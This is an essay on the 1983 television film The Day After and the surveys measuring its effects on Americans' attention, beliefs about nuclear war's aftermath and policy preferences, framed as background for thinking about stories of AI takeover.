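# The Day After and Other Nuclear-War Dramas: What They Did to Their Audiences, and What That Suggests for Stories of AI Takeover

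## The film, its audience and what people expected it to do

*The Day After* is an American television film about a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, told through people in and around two Midwestern cities. ABC broadcast it on Sunday 20 November 1983, and about 100 million people watched. For weeks beforehand, activists, officials, teachers and psychiatrists had argued in public over what it would do to viewers, and social scientists set out to measure the effect. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans that evening, before and after the film. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Few films about a catastrophe that has not happened have been studied so closely. The question behind the surveys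 was whether showing people a disaster in detail changes what they think, want or do. The same question now arises about stories of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will.

### The film

The first hour or so follows ordinary people as a crisis over Berlin worsens on the radio and television news. Russell Oakes, a surgeon, lives in suburban Kansas City and teaches at the university in Lawrence, Kansas, about 40 miles to the west. The Dahlberg family is preparing for a daughter's wedding on their farm. Billy McCoy is an airman at a missile silo. Then American missiles rise out of silos among the fields, and the people watching understand that Soviet missiles will land within about half an hour. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) puts the length of the attack at three minutes. The second hour shows the aftermath. Doctors run short of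 supplies while they sicken from radiation themselves, officials advise farmers to scrape off several inches of contaminated topsoil, and squatters kill Jim Dahlberg on his own land. Oakes, dying, walks back to the rubble of his house and weeps in the arms of a stranger who is camping there. A closing text told viewers that a real attack would in all likelihood be worse, and expressed the hope that nations and their leaders would "find the means to avert the fateful day".

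In the film's background news reports, NATO sets off nuclear warheads over Soviet troops advancing through Germany, but nobody says which superpower launched its long-range missiles first. Two documents in the Reagan Library's *The Day After* (2022), a digitised folder of White House papers, show that early viewers disagreed about where the blame fell. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer Howard Rosenberg wrote that we never know who pushed the button and that it does not matter. Kevin Hopkins, a White House aide who had seen a preview, wrote in a draft article that the film has the United States exploding the first nuclear device. He thought this irrelevant beside the horror on screen and urged other supporters of a strong defence not to complain about it.

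The makers chose that vagueness. The Department of Defense would help with the production only if the script blamed the Soviet Union, and they refused, according to Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, the fullest study of how Americans received the film. David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, told the broadcaster GBH that they wanted to make a film about what could happen to everyday Midwesterners, not a war film. To that end, they cast local people in about 65 of the 80 speaking parts, besides using thousands of extras, according to The Nation's *It’s Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality*.

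ABC's claim that the film was apolitical holds up fairly well for the origins of the war, but not for its consequences. Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who had the idea after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear power plant, made the claim throughout. Some of Ronald Reagan's officials had been telling the public that a nuclear war was survivable. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, thought that people could live through one in ditches covered with doors and dirt, given enough shovels. The screenwriter, Edward Hume, worked from books and reports that pointed the other way, and Overpeck found nothing on Hume's published list of sources that supported the officials' optimism. Another source was "Charlottesville", a fictional account of life after an attack that the journalist Nan Randall wrote for a congressional research office. Webb (2019), in *The Day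 After*, says it caught the attention of both Hume and the director, Nicholas Meyer. As the broadcast came near, Meyer dropped the official line and told journalists that ABC was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar".

### The autumn of 1983

The film came out when relations between the superpowers were poor. *Can anybody hear us?* (Brunet and Fryers, 2023) dates the decline to the late 1970s, when a period of relative calm ended and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. By late 1981, in a poll that Overpeck cites, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into restricted airspace, killing everyone on board, and Reagan called it a crime against humanity. In November NATO was due to begin placing American Pershing II missiles in West Germany in response to Soviet medium-range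 missiles that could reach any part of Europe, and huge crowds of Germans protested. The subject was sensitive enough that the film-makers dropped a reference to the deployment, according to Overpeck, though The Nation quotes a line about Pershing launchers that is still in the film.

On 30 October, three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine with tens of millions of readers, that smoke and dust from burning cities could block out the sun and cause a "nuclear winter". He and his colleagues presented the science at a conference in Washington the next day. In their standard case, a war of 5,000 megatons, daylight would fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to about −25°C, which would kill crops and livestock. As Powell recounts, other scientists later argued for a milder "nuclear fall", but in November 1983 the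 public had heard mainly the harsher version. Anyone measuring the film's effects therefore has to account for the other alarming news the public had just heard on the same subject.

Two policy ideas framed the quarrel. One was deterrence, which means preventing an attack by keeping the ability to retaliate. If each side has enough well-protected weapons to destroy the other even after being attacked first, neither gains by striking. This was American policy, and its supporters credited it with decades of peace. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, pointed out on ABC that night that nobody can demonstrate deterrence works, only that it has failed. Deterrence also depends on the enemy believing that the other side would fire back, so the mood of the American public mattered to the policy's defenders.

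The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. Sagan called it an excellent first step. By 1982 polls showed as many as eight in ten Americans in favour, though about as many doubted that the Soviets would keep to it. Critics replied that a freeze would leave thousands of warheads pointed at cities, so everything in the film could still happen. They also said it would lock in a Soviet lead and remove any reason for Moscow to negotiate reductions. One could favour both a freeze and deterrence, since a frozen arsenal can still retaliate. People disagreed about whether deterrence needed new weapons such as the Pershing II to stay believable.

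### What each camp predicted

Freeze groups expected the film to bring them recruits. One activist quoted by Overpeck saw an unprecedented chance to reach tens of millions of people who had never taken part in the nuclear debate, and Janet Michaud of the Campaign Against Nuclear War boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". The groups obtained advance copies and organized viewing parties, vigils and telephone lines around the broadcast date. Meyer had similar hopes. He had no interest in preaching to the converted and wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head".

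Conservatives expected an equally strong effect and feared it. William Rusher, publisher of the magazine *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". The evangelist Jerry Falwell called the film a pre-emptive strike on deterrence and demanded equal time for the policy's defenders. David Gergen, the White House communications director, worried instead that many viewers would come away feeling hopeless, and he objected that the film covered what a nuclear war would be like but not how to prevent one. Inside the White House, Hopkins warned in a memo of 3 November that it could have "a significant effect on public opinion".

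The film's critics predicted both hysteria and hopelessness, and tended not to distinguish between them. A frightened public might besiege Congress and force concessions, while a hopeless one would stay at home. Neither the freeze campaign nor the administration wanted a hopeless public because, as Powell notes, people in despair make poor recruits for a campaign as well as poor defenders of the nation.

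The third group of forecasts concerned distress, and politics explains these less well than the others. Currence (1983), in *Educators Issue 'Parent Advisory' On Post-Nuclear-War TV Program*, reported that the National Education Association, a teachers' union, had issued the first parent advisory in its history, urging parents not to let children watch alone under any circumstances. The American Federation of Teachers classed the film with "scare-tactic material" and would have preferred a documentary. Both unions supported a nuclear freeze, so neither had a political motive to criticise the film. Educators for Social Responsibility, a group that promoted teaching about nuclear issues, thought it unsuitable for children under 12 and feared that viewers of any age might feel powerless or depressed. Some psychiatrists advised that nobody should watch alone. Members of Physicians for Social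 Responsibility, an anti-nuclear doctors' organisation, kept the Monday after the broadcast free to help distressed viewers.

These predictions were guesses, mostly by people who stood to gain from the film being powerful or dangerous. No one put a number on the effects or said how long they would last. But almost everyone who spoke up assumed that a vivid enough picture of nuclear war would have a large effect on the people who saw it.

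### The night of the broadcast

ABC had trouble selling advertising for the film. The network cut a planned four-hour mini-series to roughly two hours and offered advertisers slots before the missiles launch. Overpeck says it reportedly sold them for less than the $135,000 per half minute it had first asked. The last hour ran without a commercial break. Another channel showed the first part of a big mini-series about John F. Kennedy that evening.

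*The Day After* drew a 46 rating and a 62 share, meaning that 46% of all American homes with a television tuned in, as did 62% of the homes that had a television on at the time. Together these figures imply that about three-quarters of homes with a television had it on at that hour. Some 38.5 million households tuned in to the film. The number of people is less certain because it depends on how many watched each set. The usual estimate of 100 million implies about 2.6 viewers per home, while Crossen and colleagues say only that more than 80 million watched. By the usual estimate, it was the largest audience a television film had ever had, though the last episode of the comedy *M\*A\*S\*H* had drawn nearly 106 million earlier that year. Overpeck thinks the controversy over the film added to its audience, which exceeded expectations by tens of millions.

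Straight after the film, ABC broadcast a live special edition of its discussion programme *Viewpoint*, chaired by Ted Koppel. In *An interview with Ted Koppel on the meaning of The Day After* (Mecklin, 2018), Koppel said the network had asked its news division for a follow-up because so many people thought the film defeatist. The surviving recording (ABC News, 1983) runs about an hour and twenty minutes without commercials. Koppel began by telling viewers to look out of the window and see that their neighbourhood was still there. He then interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who said the film dramatised the unacceptability of nuclear war, on which American policy was already based.

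The panel that followed the film included most of the views people held at the time (*Discussion panel held immediately after the broadcast of The Day After*, 2016). William F. Buckley, the founder of *National Review*, said the film's purpose was to debilitate the United States. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, called its view of the problem simple-minded and asked whether the country was supposed to make policy by "scaring ourselves to death". He argued that the war in the film would become more likely if Moscow came to think Americans had disarmed psychologically. Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary, thought the film had started exactly the right discussion. Sagan said the truth was worse than the film. Elie Wiesel, the writer and Holocaust survivor, said he was scared and saw no realistic way out.

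The panel complicates studies of the film's audience. People who stayed up for it saw the film together with an official reply and a debate, and the effects of each are hard to separate in later surveys. Koppel guessed 35 years later that 10 or 15 million people had stayed, which would be a small but not negligible share of the audience.

Koppel also kept asking whether an ordinary citizen could do anything. Shultz talked about how widely people supported arms reduction and suggested paying attention. Koppel said that this was not what he had asked, but did not get much further. When Koppel asked Wiesel the same question, Wiesel spoke of his fear instead. He said "I don't know what could be done" only later, in reply to a question about pacifism.

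### From a film to a policy

Several things have to happen before a film changes what governments do about nuclear weapons. It has to make people think about nuclear war more than they did, and keep them thinking about it after the news coverage ends. It has to leave images in their minds, and those images have to change their opinions about policy. The film will also stir up emotion, and whether fear leads to action may depend on a sense that something useful can be done. Some people then have to act, by joining a group, writing a letter or voting differently. Finally, leaders have to respond, either to the public or to the film itself. Reagan, for example, had seen *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October.

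The camps of 1983 had expectations that depended on different parts of this chain. Psychiatrists' predictions required only that the film stir emotion. The freeze campaign's hopes depended on nearly every step, but not necessarily on changing opinions, because so many Americans already favoured a freeze that the film could send some of them to a meeting without persuading anyone. Conservatives feared that emotion would quickly change policy, with little thought in between.

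Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds. Policy preference is what a person wants the government to do about it. Efficacy is the belief that an action would work and that one is able to take it, and political efficacy is that belief applied to influencing government. A woman who seldom thought about nuclear war before the broadcast might now think about it every day, so the issue has become more salient to her. If she still wants a strong arsenal and tough negotiators, her policy preference has not changed. She may also be sure that her senator would ignore a letter from her, which is low political efficacy, however frightened she is. A pollster who asked her only about the freeze would record no effect, while one who asked how often she worried would record a large one. Schofield and Pavelchak asked about salience and political efficacy separately for this sort of reason.

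Research on persuasion already gave reason to expect the links to differ in strength. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, published the year before the film, opens by describing how American social scientists who began to study propaganda in the 1940s expected a gullible public but found one that was hard to persuade. Later work kept finding that propaganda strengthens people's existing preferences and seldom changes them. Little of this entered the debate over *The Day After*, in which both sides more or less assumed the public was gullible.

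## How far it moved attention and mental pictures of nuclear war

Most researchers who asked people how much they thought about nuclear war found that they thought about it more after *The Day After* than before. In one of the main studies, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 1985, the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman questioned the same people before and after the broadcast. The changes were mostly in attention and information. Respondents had nuclear war more on their minds and had grimmer ideas of what an attack would leave behind. Their policy preferences did not measurably change, and Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reported the same for one study of the film after another.

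Fiske, a social psychologist, reviewed more than 50 studies of how Americans had thought, felt and acted about nuclear war since 1945, and *The Day After* was her largest single source of data. Much of the material was conference papers and unpublished manuscripts, and some of the samples were classrooms, so findings that several studies share are more reliable than those from any one study.

Fiske thought the average American lived with the threat of nuclear war much as a friend of hers lived with about a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer. The friend was afraid when somebody asked her about it, and she wanted treatment that worked, but most of the time she didn't think about it. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, and most Americans expected to die if it came. In a *Newsweek* poll from autumn 1981 that Powell cites, 18% said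 they thought and worried about nuclear war frequently, while 47% said they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds.

*The Day After* made it harder for people to put the threat of nuclear war out of mind. In a poll by Qube, a cable television service, people were far less likely to say they did so after the film. A 15-year-old in New Rochelle, New York, told a reporter that nuclear war had always been at the back of her mind but that the show "really woke me up". Feldman and Sigelman found the strongest effect on attention among less-educated viewers, perhaps because they had come across less on the subject before.

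### Watching the film and hearing about it

Feldman and Sigelman also found that people thought more about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about it or talked it over with others. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp and seven colleagues, who ran another of the studies in Fiske's review, attributed the temporary rise in attention to the media coverage as a whole rather than to the film. Schofield and Pavelchak's results are consistent with this, since both viewers and non-viewers in their household survey reported thinking more about nuclear war afterwards.

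This is a publicity effect, a change that comes from the news coverage and talk around a film and so reaches people who never watched it. The film had plenty of publicity to cause one. *Newsweek* put it on the cover, and Overpeck describes articles in the major papers on subjects ranging from the special effects to conservatives' objections. ABC distributed half a million viewing guides, and Ground Zero, an anti-nuclear group, handed out another 200,000. Pollsters also took up the subject. Powell found seven questions in a polling archive that asked Americans in 1983 how likely a nuclear war was, and four of them date from November or later.

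Comparing people who saw a film with people who did not does not reliably measure the film's effect, because the publicity around it can also influence those who don't watch. Suppose that before the broadcast, 50% of future viewers and 40% of future non-viewers call nuclear war a serious concern. Afterwards the figures are 62% and 48%, a rise of 12 points among viewers and 8 among non-viewers.

A researcher who surveyed people only after the broadcast would find viewers 14 points more concerned than non-viewers and might credit the film with the whole gap, although 10 of those points were there beforehand. A researcher who surveyed people before and after would subtract the non-viewers' 8-point rise from the viewers' 12-point rise and credit the film with 4 points. That is a fair estimate of the effect of watching but a poor estimate of the film's effect on the country, because some of the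 8-point rise came from articles and arguments that would not have existed without the film. If half the population watched, average concern rose by 10 points, and watching accounts for only 2 of them. The other 8 combine the effects of the film's publicity and everything else in the news that autumn, such as nuclear winter and the new missiles in Europe. Comparing viewers with non-viewers cannot separate these effects, because both groups were exposed to the publicity and the other news.

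Even the 4-point figure could be too low or too high. If viewers talked to non-viewers at work on Monday, some of the film's effect would have spread to the comparison group, making the figure too low. It would be too high if the people who chose to watch were already becoming more interested in the subject.

Surveys taken shortly before the broadcast have a related weakness. Crossen and colleagues did their "before" interviews on the evening itself, when the publicity had already had most of its effect, so their comparison could measure only what the film added that night. Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier and were more likely to capture the effect of the build-up, but the controversy had already begun. No one seems to have had a baseline from before the public had heard of the film.

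In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) and his colleagues tested 63 students before and after the film and compared them with 316 who had not seen it. The non-viewers' attitudes shifted as well, which the researchers attributed to the surrounding programmes and discussion. This meant the non-viewers were not an unaffected control group.

### Who chose to watch

Americans who watched *The Day After* chose it over alternatives such as a mini-series about Kennedy, and they differed from those who didn't watch. The first of three studies in the thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that exposure to the film had no effect on attitudes or behaviour, but that people who felt more control over political events were likelier to watch. Someone who surveyed only afterwards would have found that viewers felt more politically capable than non-viewers, and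 could easily have concluded that the film had made them feel that way.

*Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting* (Miller and Quarles, 1984) addresses this question more directly than most studies. Miller and Quarles telephoned 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it, including both viewers and nonviewers. They also asked whether people intended to watch, which lets a researcher compare viewers with a similar group, the people who had planned to watch.

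Miller and Quarles studied agenda-setting, the idea that coverage of an issue changes how important people think it is, whether or not it changes their opinions about it. Walter Lippmann had a similar idea in 1922, when he compared the press to a searchlight beam that "moves restlessly about" (quoted at the start of *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*). To test the idea, Miller and Quarles asked people to weigh nuclear war against inflation, unemployment, American military involvement abroad, and crime.

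The Knoxville study found that watching the film caused people to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but made no difference to how important they rated nuclear war next to the other four issues. A likely explanation is that naming an issue and ranking it are different tasks. A man who has just seen Kansas City destroyed may mention nuclear war when asked what worries him, but if he is out of work, he may still rank unemployment higher when the interviewer lists it. The study could also have missed a modest change in how people ranked the issues. With 92 people in one group and 232 in the other, a difference smaller than roughly 9 to 12 percentage points, depending on the question, could plausibly be due to chance.

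Viewers also discussed nuclear war more than non-viewers did. Miller and Quarles attributed this to selective exposure, meaning that people already talking about the subject chose to watch. Feldman and Sigelman's finding about newspapers and conversation has the same problem. Talking about nuclear war may lead people to think about it, but people who are thinking about it also start conversations and read articles. A panel reduces the problem because the researchers know how much each person thought about the subject beforehand, but something may still have happened between the two interviews that led a person to both think and talk about it.

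### Nuclear war against the economy

Powell collected 69 national surveys from 1982 to 1994 that asked Americans to choose the country's top problem or concern. On 8 December 1983, eighteen days after the broadcast, 18% chose something connected with nuclear war. That was twice the year's average of 9%, but 52% still chose economic concerns.

The film probably caused part of this doubling, but it is hard to say how much. Powell counted answers such as "breakdown in disarmament negotiations" as concern about nuclear war, and Soviet negotiators had walked out of the missile talks in Geneva on 23 November, three days after the broadcast. People who chose such an answer in December may have been thinking of the walkout rather than the film. The surveys also worded their questions differently, which may explain some of the difference between the single poll and the yearly average.

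When a poll asks for the top problem, each person gets one answer, so the share naming nuclear war can rise only if the share naming something else falls. It may rise simply because another problem has become less pressing. Nuclear concerns came closest to matching economic ones in 1985, two years after the film, when fewer people than usual named the economy. In the autumn of 1983, many Americans were still more worried about jobs and prices than about nuclear war.

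### How long it lasted

Schofield and Pavelchak, in their household survey, and J. P. Reser of James Cook University in Australia both found that the rise in attention faded after several weeks. Some people lost interest much sooner. In group interviews six months after the broadcast, one high school student recalled that he and his friends had thought the film a "flop" and had tired of it as a topic within a few days, although others said it had made them want to vote or get involved in politics.

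David Rubin and Constance Cummings, who studied television news coverage of both the film and nuclear winter, offered one reason why attention did not last. In a 1989 article that Powell discusses, they argued that the publicity had created a chance for public debate perhaps unmatched since Hiroshima, and that television news wasted it. Network journalists already assumed that life would not survive a nuclear war, so they saw little point in pursuing further evidence of this. They accepted it without much questioning and then largely ignored it. Rubin and Cummings called television a "silent, willing partner of government" in keeping nuclear issues out of the national consciousness.

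The account of the journalists' habits is more convincing than the charge of partnership. Journalists drop a story when it stops producing anything new, and they would have dropped this one whether or not that suited the government. "Out of the national consciousness" is also too strong, because about 60% of Americans told pollsters that December that nuclear war worried them a lot, about as many as in September. Television news probably just gave people few new reasons to think about the subject. The film aired on a single evening, after weeks of argument about it, and once the public had seen it and not panicked, there was less to argue about. Attention fell as the coverage thinned out, which fits the view of Oskamp and his colleagues that the coverage had produced most of it.

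### What attention does to an opinion

Fiske drew from earlier psychological research the general rule that salience makes a person's existing response more extreme, so thinking more about an issue does not by itself push people towards one side of it. People's thoughts about a subject become more focused as they dwell on it, their feelings grow stronger as they attend to them, and they are more likely to act on an attitude when it is at the front of their minds. After two weeks of thinking about a freeze, a woman who vaguely favoured it may become a firm supporter, while her neighbour, who vaguely thought the Soviets understood only strength, may become surer of that.

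Overpeck describes two families who fit the rule closely. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour*, a public television news programme, followed the Levys, who supported deterrence, and the Bartons, who supported the freeze. Gene Levy took the film for propaganda and the start of a media campaign "to stop Americans from defending themselves". His wife called it psychological warfare. The Bartons thought it a slap in the face to people who had been complacent about nuclear arsenals, and expected the public to become active and vocal. Neither family could point to a particular part of the film they agreed or disagreed with. They agreed on its message, and each family judged that message by the opinions they already held.

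But both families had taken part in public demonstrations on the issue in the months before. One would most expect the rule to hold for people that committed, so they reveal little about viewers who had hardly considered the matter. For viewers in general, Fiske's best evidence is that beliefs that were already bleak became bleaker. That fits the rule, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people learned from the film. If attention alone had caused the change, one would expect nearly every gloomy belief about nuclear war to deepen, including the belief that one was coming. If people were learning, their beliefs should have changed mainly about things the film depicted. The evidence on what they came to believe is closer to this second pattern.

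### What people pictured

Before the film, Americans expected nuclear war to be horrible but pictured it vaguely. When Fiske and two colleagues asked people by telephone to describe what they imagined, their answers contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and more about wrecked things than about hurt people. A typical abstract answer was "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." One of the more concrete answers included buildings on fire, screaming, and not knowing what to do next. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human misery.

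Fiske wondered whether telephone interviews encourage vague answers, and some therapists did report patients with vivid visions of the end of the world. But people who seek out a therapist known as a peace activist are an unusual group. She judged the surveys a better guide to how ordinary citizens pictured nuclear war. People had also given interviewers much the same descriptions in 1954.

In the 1950s about 40% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and by 1983 about 70% did. In the early 1950s people talked to interviewers about panic, food shortages and broken transport after an atomic attack, and 68% thought the military would protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. Thirty years later, people said little about the aftermath because they did not expect to live to see it.

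The second hour of *The Day After* follows people who were not killed at once, a part of nuclear war that Americans had stopped picturing. The film most clearly influenced beliefs about this aftermath. Studies by Feldman and Sigelman and by Oskamp and his colleagues found people considerably more pessimistic after the broadcast about whether there would be enough shelters, medical care and food. They expected fewer survivors and more social chaos, thought it less likely that they would live through a war themselves, and had less hope that the country could rebuild. Viewers could have picked up most of these beliefs from watching Oakes's hospital run out of supplies or the Dahlbergs' farm fail. Young people and those with little political experience were most likely to tell Oskamp's team that they had learned a lot. An 11-year-old in Evanston, Illinois, said that people in horror films "just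 get killed and that's it", while the characters in this one "had to go through all the aftereffects".

However, the questions in these two studies, as Fiske reports them, measured beliefs about conditions after an attack, such as food supplies, rather than mental pictures. Someone can become sure that hospitals would fail without picturing a single patient, so the surveys don't show whether the film led people to picture injured people instead of ruined buildings. Researchers could easily have found out by repeating the Pittsburgh question after the broadcast and counting the concrete details in the answers.

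The film also did not raise people's estimates of how likely nuclear war was, the belief that matters most for how frightened they ought to be. There was no increase in either the studies that Fiske reviewed or the national polls that Powell sorted by month for 1983. This makes sense, because the film shows in detail what a war would do but little about how one would start.

Not everyone came away with a darker picture of nuclear war. A teacher in Denver reported that a group of students who had been reading about nuclear winter thought the film had made nuclear war look too survivable.

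## Why opinions on nuclear policy barely moved

*The Day After* convinced many viewers that hospitals would fail and food would run out after a nuclear attack, but as far as researchers could measure, it did not make them want different policies. The surveys may have found no change because opinions stayed the same or because researchers interviewed too few people to detect a change, so the size of the surveys matters as much as their results.

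### The telephone survey

Crossen and colleagues, led by William Adams of George Washington University, interviewed 510 people across the country by telephone on 20 November before the film began, and another 418 after it ended. They asked about defence spending, a mutual nuclear freeze, disarmament, how likely and how severe a nuclear war would be, and whether ordinary people could affect matters of war and peace. They also asked whether nuclear war was more likely under Reagan or Walter Mondale, the former vice-president running for the Democratic nomination.

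The shares for and against a mutual freeze were the same in both groups, as was the share opposed to unilateral disarmament, in which the United States would give up its weapons whatever the Soviets did. Beliefs about the likelihood and severity of nuclear war also held steady, and adjusting for age, education, sex and party did not change these results. The result on severity is a little odd, since other researchers found people much gloomier about the aftermath. Perhaps people who already expected to die could not become much more pessimistic on a general question about severity.

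In the summary of their paper, the team describe these as results about viewers but don't say whether all 418 people in the later group had watched the film. Roughly half the country saw it. If the interviewers talked to whoever picked up the phone, about half of the later group had not seen it, and any change among viewers would look about half its true size. If they kept only people who had watched, they were comparing a self-selected audience with a cross-section of the public.

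### How small a change it could detect

Two random samples from the same population will differ a little by luck. The usual measure of how much is the standard error of the difference between two proportions:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who give a certain answer before and after, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. If national opinion has not changed, the gap between p₁ and p₂ will be smaller than 1.96 standard errors about 95% of the time, so researchers usually treat only a larger gap as evidence of change.

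SimpleStudy's *The Making of The Day After, Screening, and Controversy*, a set of revision notes for school pupils, reports that polls in 1983 averaged 72% in favour of the freeze and 20% against. With 0.72 for both proportions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2016/510 + 0.2016/418), or about 0.030, which gives a 95% margin of error of just under 6 percentage points. Revision notes are a weak source, but the margin would be similar, about 5.4 points, with the 77% support that Fiske reports.

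So support for a freeze could have risen from 72% to 77% that night, with more than eight million adults changing their minds, and the survey would probably have shown no significant change. Even a true rise of 6 points would have been statistically significant only a little more than half the time, because chance would often have made the measured rise smaller than the real one. A true rise of 3 points would have been significant less than one time in five. For a four-in-five chance of detection, support would have had to rise by about 8 points. If only half the later group had watched, that would have required a rise of about 16 points among viewers.

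The subgroup figures are much less precise. If a fifth of each sample was under 25, for example, the team would have been comparing about 100 young people with about 85, and the margin of error would have been 13 points either way. The survey is good evidence that the film did not cause the mass conversion conservatives feared, but weak evidence that nobody changed their mind.

### The one shift, towards Reagan

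The film did coincide with one clear change, and it favoured the president. Before the broadcast, nearly 47% of those interviewed refused to say whether Reagan or Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Afterwards, 58% refused. The standard error for that comparison is about 3.3 points, so chance alone would produce an 11-point gap in about one survey in a thousand. The survey covered at least seven subjects, which made a chance result on one of them more likely, but a gap this large would still be very unusual.

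Crossen and colleagues called it a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, after the public's tendency to gather behind a president in a crisis. That label seems too strong for people declining to answer a question. Someone who won't blame either man has not necessarily warmed to Reagan, although the rise in refusals presumably came mostly from people who would otherwise have blamed him.

There are at least three other possible explanations for the refusals. Viewers had just watched a war that no identifiable person starts, which may have made it harder to blame a particular president for the next one. Some may have found it distasteful to take sides between two politicians minutes after seeing Kansas City burn. And some of the later interviews may have overlapped with Shultz's official reply to the film on *Viewpoint*. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't ask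 people why they refused.

In a *Time* poll that Overpeck cites, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching the film, and fewer thought a war likely. The telephone survey, however, found no change in beliefs about the likelihood of war, so neither poll is strong evidence alone. But neither supports the idea that the film turned the public against the administration.

### The other studies

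Fiske cites 14 references for the statement that the film did not change policy preferences, but that count somewhat overstates the evidence. Two are press reports, in *Time* and the *New York Times*, and may rest partly on polls that also appear elsewhere in the list. The other 12 are the work of 11 research teams, since Schofield and Pavelchak wrote two of them, and one psychologist, D. J. Baumann, belonged to two teams. Six of the papers came from a single meeting of the American Psychological Association in Toronto in August 1984.

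Some research teams used national samples and others used classrooms, and they asked their second round of questions anywhere from minutes to months after the broadcast. The timing matters because a film might change opinions slowly, as people argue about it and think it over. If this one had, the later surveys should have found changes that interviews on the night could not.

Counting null results can mislead, though, because several small studies can all miss the same small effect. If each of the 11 studies had been as large as the telephone survey, and the film had raised support for a freeze by 6 points, the chance that all 11 would miss it would be less than one in a thousand. If the film had raised support by 3 points, the chance would be more than one in ten. Most of the studies were smaller than the telephone survey, which made them more likely to miss an effect. It would have been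 better to combine the measured changes from every study, including those too small to be significant, and see whether they leaned one way.

Panel studies, which question the same people twice, partly make up for small samples because lasting differences between people drop out of the comparison and only changed answers affect the result. If one person in ten answered differently the second time, a panel of 400 would have a margin of error of about 3 points, roughly half that of the telephone survey. Feldman and Sigelman found no change in a panel of this kind. Taken together, the studies make a shift of 5 or 6 points unlikely, but a shift of 2 or 3 points is still possible.

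### A question most people had already answered

Opinion may have barely moved because of a ceiling effect: most people already supported the freeze, so support had little room to rise. Nicholas Meyer hoped to reach people who had not yet "formed an opinion" (quoted in Powell), but the 1983 averages leave only about 8% of the public in that position on the freeze. If the film had won over half of them and nobody else, support would have risen by 4 points, too few for the telephone survey to detect reliably.

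The same persuasive effect would be easier to detect on a less popular policy. Suppose the film converts one in ten of the people who don't already support a proposal. Support would rise by 2.8 points if it started at 72%, and by 7.8 points if it started at 22%. The telephone survey would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the larger gain. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reported that 22% of 1,540 adults interviewed favoured a unilateral freeze, in which the United States would stop building weapons without waiting for the Soviets.

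Crossen and colleagues asked about unilateral disarmament, a more drastic step, and the share of people opposed to it did not change. That share had plenty of room to fall, so the ceiling effect can't be the whole explanation. The test is imperfect, though, because the film could convince someone that there are too many missiles without convincing them that the United States should give up all its missiles while Moscow keeps its own.

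Defence spending is a fairer test than either. Opinion on it was less one-sided than on the freeze, and a person can want to spend somewhat less without wanting to disarm. If the film had frightened people into wanting fewer weapons, a change should have appeared here, but neither the telephone survey nor Fiske's review found one. The ceiling effect also fails to explain why support for a freeze did not fall from 72 percent, since a viewer could have concluded from the film that America needed more missiles to deter a Soviet attack.

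### Loyalties and propaganda

Fiske argues more broadly that the media inform people but rarely change their politics. She traces policy preferences to the groups people belong to, their lifelong values and the traumatic events they have lived through. Because friends and relatives reinforce these preferences and most people pay little attention to politics, one evening of television is unlikely to change them.

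This seems right as a general account of political opinion, but opinion on the freeze does not fit it very well. By Fiske's figures, support was much the same among men and women, the young and the old, and the rich and the poor. With 77% in favour, many of Reagan's voters must have disagreed with him about it. People rarely reach that level of agreement by following their party, although the public may still have made up its mind long before the film. Groups did differ on whether to use nuclear weapons at all, which men and older people accepted somewhat more readily.

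Loyalties matter more in explaining how committed people took the film. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* interviewed the Levys, a family who supported deterrence. When the interviewer asked Helene Levy whether the film portrayed the aftermath accurately, she said that it "may or may not be factual", but that one had to consider who had produced it. By distrusting ABC, she could discount the whole film without disputing any particular scene.

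Overpeck uses an idea from the communication scholar Celeste Condit to explain why the Levys and the pro-freeze Bartons reacted so differently. Condit argued that viewers can agree on what a programme means and still judge it differently because their values differ.

The administration also claimed that the film was consistent with its policy. Powell describes a White House plan, set out in a memo of 9 November, to leave viewers with renewed support for deterrence. Officials were to write talking points for Reagan appointees and conservative columnists, a digest of arms control policy for the press, and a question-and-answer guide for military base commanders around the world. Defence officials would also be available to local talk shows. Two days after the broadcast, Reagan called the film "well-handled" and said people learned nothing new from it, since the horror of nuclear war was "why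 we're doing what we're doing".

So a supporter of deterrence could reject the film as propaganda or accept it as an argument for deterrence without changing sides. The filmmakers made the second reading easier by leaving it vague how the war began. Someone who believed that only strength restrained Moscow could assume that the Soviets had started it.

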